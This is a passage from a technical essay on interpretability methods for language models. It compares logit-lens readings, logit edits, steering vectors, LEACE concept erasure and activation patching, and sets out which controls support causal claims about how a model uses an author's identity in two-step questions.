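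This only partly supports the earlier ranking. Bhalla and colleagues found that the lenses outperformed steering vectors from about halfway to three-quarters of the way through their models. In the tool experiment, the best method depends on depth, as expected if the $W_U$ directions work mainly by affecting the output directly. The tool test is also stricter, because the model has to produce the whole name after an edit that promotes only its first token. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses the unembedding direction as a similar control, to test whether the output vocabulary's directions are enough for steering at image tokens.

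$W_U$ can help in choosing a layer to steer, even where it provides a poor steering direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the ordinary logit lens strongly predicts where steering vectors work, even though it doesn't account for the mismatch between layers.

Vectors from the Jacobian lens, which include the average response of later layers, steer well across many newer models. Murphy and Brostow added them about halfway through 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, the chosen word then ranked first among 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the 300 words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the rate was only 52% at that depth, but 98.7% about three-quarters of the way through. The side effects on other words were also fairly predictable, as the changes in their log-probabilities had an average rank correlation of 0.70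 with those expected from the overlap between the words' vectors. However, ranking first among fixed candidates is an easier test than producing readable text on a topic, and it doesn't show whether plain columns of $W_U$ would have done as well.

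## What the results say about the information in a layer

Researchers use lens readings and logit edits to support three claims that are easy to confuse. If the lens ranks "King" near the top after layer 17 on the *Misery* prompt, the token is readable from that one hidden state. To claim that the author's identity is present in the layer, a researcher needs a function of the hidden state that predicts the author across many prompts. To claim that the model uses the author's identity, the researcher has to show that changing the identity while keeping the rest of the hidden state the same would change the answer.

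A readable token may be weak evidence about the author. "King" is also an ordinary word for a monarch, and the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text, so the same token might rank high for any novel. Information can also be present without being readable. In the medical experiment by Basu and colleagues, a probe detected emergencies although the lens ranked words such as "ambulance" around 13,000th. Information can even be present and readable without affecting a particular output. In Anthropic's experiments, "Spanish" was readable in two tasks, but swapping it for "French" changed Claude's output in only one of them.

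A logit edit tests only a narrow form of the claim that later layers use the information in a hidden state. It tests whether they respond when the hidden state at one position moves along one direction. Li and colleagues describe their edit as eliminating the information about the bridge entity as observed through the logit lens. The reference to the logit lens matters because most of that information may lie outside the edited logit.

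### One logit out of 32,000

When $W_U$ has rank $d$, the pseudo-inverse recovers the hidden state exactly from the full list of logits, $h = z\,W_U^{+}$, so the simplified lens loses nothing. (With the final normalisation included, it loses only the vector's length and, under LayerNorm, its mean.) The same identity applies to linear probes. If a probe multiplies the hidden state by a column vector $p$, its score is

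$$h\,p = z\,(W_U^{+} p) ,$$

which is a weighted sum of logits. Anything a linear probe can find in the hidden state, another linear probe can find in the list of logits. When people say that the lens missed something, they mean that it didn't show up in the few top-ranked tokens they read.

In the emergency-word example, Basu and colleagues trained their probe on hidden states averaged over all the input positions but applied the lens only at the last position, so the probe and the lens were applied to different vectors. But because the simplified lens is linear, averaging the logits over the same positions would preserve everything the probe used, however low "ambulance" ranked.

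Editing one token's logit moves the hidden state along a single direction and leaves its components at right angles to that direction unchanged.

Suppose hidden states for King's books differ from those for other books by one within-group standard deviation along each of 100 perpendicular directions. Together, these directions separate the two groups by $\sqrt{100}=10$ standard deviations. If the edit removes the difference along one direction, the separation is still $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. A later layer that combines all 100 directions would be barely affected.

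Lowering the score for "King" to the minimum could even make King's books easier to identify. If the researcher applies the edit only to prompts about those books, an unusually low score for "King" identifies them as reliably as a high score did before.

A null result doesn't show that the information is absent. It may not even show that the model ignores the "King" direction, because the achieved change may be small, attention may bring in a copy of the information from another position, or later layers may counteract the edit. But if the achieved change is large and the score stays low in later layers, a null result is evidence against the claim that the answer depends on that one direction at that position.

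### Explaining a drop in the answer

When suppressing "King" makes "American" less likely, at least four explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Cause of the drop | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | The edit itself lowers "American" | The drop remains with all later attention and MLP outputs frozen at their unedited values |
| Overlap between related words | The edit also weakens words such as "Twain" or "novelist" | Lowering "Twain" by the same amount causes a similar drop |
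| General damage | Later layers receive an unusual hidden state | An equally long edit in a meaningless direction causes a similar drop and also harms unrelated predictions |
| Use of the author's identity | Later layers look up this author's nationality | Exchanging the scores of "King" and "Christie" makes the model answer "British" |

Several of these may contribute to the same drop, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists at all.

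General damage is a problem for every method that edits hidden states. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful interventions may remove a property more completely but also cause more collateral damage. A change in behaviour could then come from either the removal or the damage.

Replacing the state with a natural one has the same difficulty, as Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found with Pythia 160M in *Copying Before Suppression*. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the model preferred the repeated name, and the right name's logit minus the wrong name's averaged −0.753. They replaced the hidden states at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with states from a prompt that had another name there. The average difference rose to +0.200, which looks like evidence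 that the model used the repeated name.

They then inserted random vectors of the same length, and the difference rose to +0.167, so the effect came almost entirely from disrupting the original state rather than from the replacement name. In the fully trained model, both replacements cut the difference from 3.790 to about −0.33. Disrupting a state can therefore improve an answer as well as worsen it, and a researcher who expects it only to lower performance will misread some results.

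Replacing "King" with "Christie" is the strongest test in the table because, like replacing "spider" with "ant", it should lead to a particular new answer. The edit could also produce that answer by pushing directly towards "British", so the researcher still needs a run with the later layers frozen.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) gives a more general reason to prefer exchanges. It measures how completely each intervention changes the target property and how little it changes others, and finds a trade-off between the two in every leading method tested. Changing a property to another value was more complete and more reliable than removing it, even when the two methods were otherwise nearly identical.

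### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes far more than one token's score. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced its use as a causal test, which removes a property such as part of speech from a word's representation, passes the result to the word-prediction layer, and measures how the predictions change. If they stay the same, the model probably didn't need the property.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for such a removal. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether King wrote the book, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the hidden states. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the erased state is

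$$h' = h - \frac{(h-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta^T}{\delta\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta^T}\;\delta .$$

LEACE makes the two groups' average hidden states equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. No linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess, a guarantee known as linear guardedness. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the hidden states have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, LEACE removes the component along a single steering direction.

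So LEACE may also change only one direction. In the example with 100 directions, it would remove the direction in which the group averages differ, which is a combination of all 100. That would reduce the separation of the averages from 10 standard deviations to zero, whereas the logit edit reduced it to 9.95. LEACE finds its direction from labelled hidden states, while the logit edit takes one from $W_U$ and uses no data on how the layer represents King's books.

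A second version, Oracle LEACE, uses the label of each prompt. If a share $p$ of the prompts are about King's books, it subtracts $(1-p)\delta$ from their hidden states and adds $p\,\delta$ to all the others, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages. With one King prompt in ten, it moves the King states by nine-tenths of the difference and the rest by one-tenth in the opposite direction, which makes the averages equal. A logit edit also requires the researcher to know the bridge entity, but it moves only the King states and isn't designed to match their average to that of the others.

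The guarantee covers only linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear ones, including small neural networks, may still recover the concept. Later transformer layers are nonlinear, so they might recover it too. Even a linear score can sometimes rank the two groups better than chance, because two distributions with equal averages can still differ. Other erasers, such as RLACE, use different criteria. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as training a linear predictor to find the concept and a linear transformation to hide it from that predictor.

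Two-step questions create a more serious problem for erasure. Let $a$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the author, and let $y$ mark the author's nationality in the same way. Each author in the dataset has one nationality, so $y = aM$ for some fixed matrix $M$. If the eraser removes all covariance between the hidden state and the author, then

$$\text{Cov}(h', y) = \text{Cov}(h', a)\,M = 0 .$$

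Erasing information about the author also erases all linear information about the nationality. So "American" could become less likely even if the model had inferred the country directly from the book, without ever identifying the author.

SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the hidden state and a chosen task label, can't solve this, because here erasing the concept contradicts preserving that covariance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers erasing a concept separately within groups that share a task label. For nationality, this would remove the differences among American authors but keep those between American and British ones.

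A logit edit can weaken "King" while leaving the score of "American" roughly unchanged, which full erasure of the author can't do. It also needs only one prompt and a name, whereas erasure needs labelled prompts for every author and removes up to $k-1$ directions for $k$ authors. With 500 authors, that is up to 499 of LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. But a null result is much more informative after erasure, because if the model still gives the same answer, later layers don't need any linear information about the author at that position.

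### Activation patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes amnesic probing, which measures the effect of removing information, from activation patching, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. If a researcher copies the last hidden state from "The nationality of the author of *Murder on the Orient Express* is" into the *Misery* run and the model answers "British", something in the copied state was sufficient for that answer.

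A copied state is more likely than an edited one to resemble the states that later layers normally receive, though its combination with the unedited states at other positions may still be new. If the copied state already contains "British", the experiment shows nothing about how the model used the author. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing questions that have the same final answer.

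Patching a whole state can't show which feature mattered, as Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge of their own experiment. A logit edit at least targets a specific feature.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used both a whole-state patch and a single direction on the same task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks through words arranged as either a grid or a ring, and measured which arrangement's neighbours it preferred. Copying the last position's state in late layers transferred almost all of the preference. Adding the average difference between grid and ring states at strength 5 recovered about 45% of the gap.

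Their controls make the second result convincing. Reversing the direction reversed the effect, while a random vector of the same length and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But the direction was much less effective than patching for pairs of neighbours that hadn't appeared in the text. It carried only part of the information in the whole state, and some predictions depended on the rest, which could easily be true of "King" as well.

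### Interventions that activate dormant pathways

A patch can also be restricted to one direction of the hidden state, which makes it more like a logit edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such patches can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with the hidden state $h=(x,0,x)$ and the output $y=2h_2+h_3$, which always equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant. Now copy the component along $(1,1,0)$ from an input $x'$ into a run on $x$. The hidden state becomes

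$$\left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output becomes $x'$. The patch has taken a difference in the first number, which the output ignores, and written half of it into the second. It controls the output perfectly, although the network normally transmits $x$ through the third number.

A logit edit can have the same effect. Suppose a token's column is $(1,1,0)$, so its logit is $x$. The shortest change that lowers the logit to zero gives $(\tfrac x2, -\tfrac x2, x)$ and an output of 0. The token was readable and the edit eliminated the output, even though the unedited network computed its output from the third number alone.

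Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the component along it produces a desired output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What they copied | Hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
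|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the direction had a large effect while the whole layer had almost none. Most of the effect vanished without the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so it ignores at least three-quarters of the dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such combinations. The residual-stream direction passed the same test. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" meant ignored by the three attention heads that copy the name.)

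Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about the geometry of the network. They point out that the third number in the toy network also fails the test, although Makelov and colleagues treat it as the true pathway. Patching it from $x'=5$ into $x=1$ gives an output of 5, but removing the disconnected part of its direction reduces the output to 1.8.

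That calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, would make the discrepancy larger. In this example, rescaling removes the discrepancy and returns the output to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network is so small that both directions reduce to the same vector and the test can't distinguish them.

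The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant structure. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so nothing in the training encouraged it to generalise beyond that pair. Makelov and colleagues address the first kind of objection in their paper. They argue that several components can share a signal, so shifting the preference by 46.7% through one of them is significant even if the prediction rarely changes.

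The strongest evidence, which I find hard to dismiss, is that effective directions were also found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. Because the method works on random weights, its success alone can't show that training put a variable in the MLP.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a researcher splits a hidden state into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. Even patching the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful, has an effect 17 points larger than patching the whole state.

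A trained direction can change a model's answer more than replacing the entire input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to the training objective, because DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input removed most of the excess.

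Logit edits are less exposed to this problem because their direction comes from $W_U$ rather than from a search for large effects. Choosing the layer and strength with the largest effect, as in memory injection, reintroduces some of the problem. Logit edits also usually act on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such experiments there because every earlier contribution at that position has to pass through it. This makes a dormant pathway less likely but doesn't rule one out. Researchers can check for one by testing whether the later components that respond to the edit stay within the range of values they take on ordinary prompts. In the toy network, the second number would fail this check because it is always zero without the edit.

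### Measurements for a sound claim

Consider the claim that LLaMA-2-7B uses "King" at layer 17 to answer the *Misery* question. To support it, a researcher should report:

1. The achieved change in the logit of each edited token.
2. The length of $\Delta h$ relative to the hidden state.
3. The direct effect on "American", measured against rivals such as "British" and "Canadian".
4. The effect of suppressing a related word such as "Twain", and of an equally long edit with no meaning.
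5. The effects on all tested questions, with increases in the answer's probability left in.
6. The effects at several strengths, including edits that raise "King".

The related-word control needs two versions, one that matches the logit change and one that matches the length of the edit, because an edit that lowers the logit for "Twain" as much as the original edit lowers the logit for "King" will usually have a different length.

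A probe can add a check that doesn't rely on $W_U$. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures selectivity by how little an edit changes a probe's predictions for a property it should leave alone. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probe's probabilities before and after the edit, the score is

$$\text{Sel} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{TV}}(p',p)}{\max\{1-\min_i p_i,\ \max_i p_i\}} ,$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose a probe is 90% sure that the prompt is about a book and 10% sure that it is about a film, and the edit changes this to 80% and 20%. The distance is 0.1 and the largest possible distance is 0.9, so the selectivity is 0.89.

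The following results are invented. The effects are changes in the logit of "American" minus the average logit of "British" and "Canadian".

| Edit | Change in the edited logit | Length of $\Delta h$ | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "King" | −6 | 20% | −0.10 | −1.5 |
| Lower "King" half as far | −3 | 10% | −0.05 | −0.7 |
| Raise "King" | +3 | 10% | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| Lower "Twain", same logit change | −6 | 25% | −0.10 | −0.3 |
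| Lower "Twain", same length | −4.8 | 20% | −0.08 | −0.2 |
| "King" edit with randomly flipped signs | 0 | 20% | 0 | −0.2 |

These figures would be good evidence that the answer depends on the "King" direction. The direct effect accounts for only 0.1 of the drop of 1.5, and suppressing "Twain" causes a drop of at most 0.3, even though the edit that matches the logit change is longer than the "King" edit. The effect grows steadily with the strength of the edit and reverses when the edit raises "King". If the "Twain" rows showed a drop of about 1.4, overlap between related words would explain most of the result. A similar drop in the last row would suggest general damage.

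A result on one question can't support a general claim about two-step reasoning. Even if suppressing "King" gave similar results on many questions, it wouldn't show whether the layers above 17 look up the author's nationality or use "King" in some less direct way. Swapping "King" with "Christie" would help distinguish these possibilities. If "British" becomes the top answer and the edit does little to raise it directly, a lookup is the most natural explanation. If "American" falls but "British" doesn't rise, both explanations remain possible.
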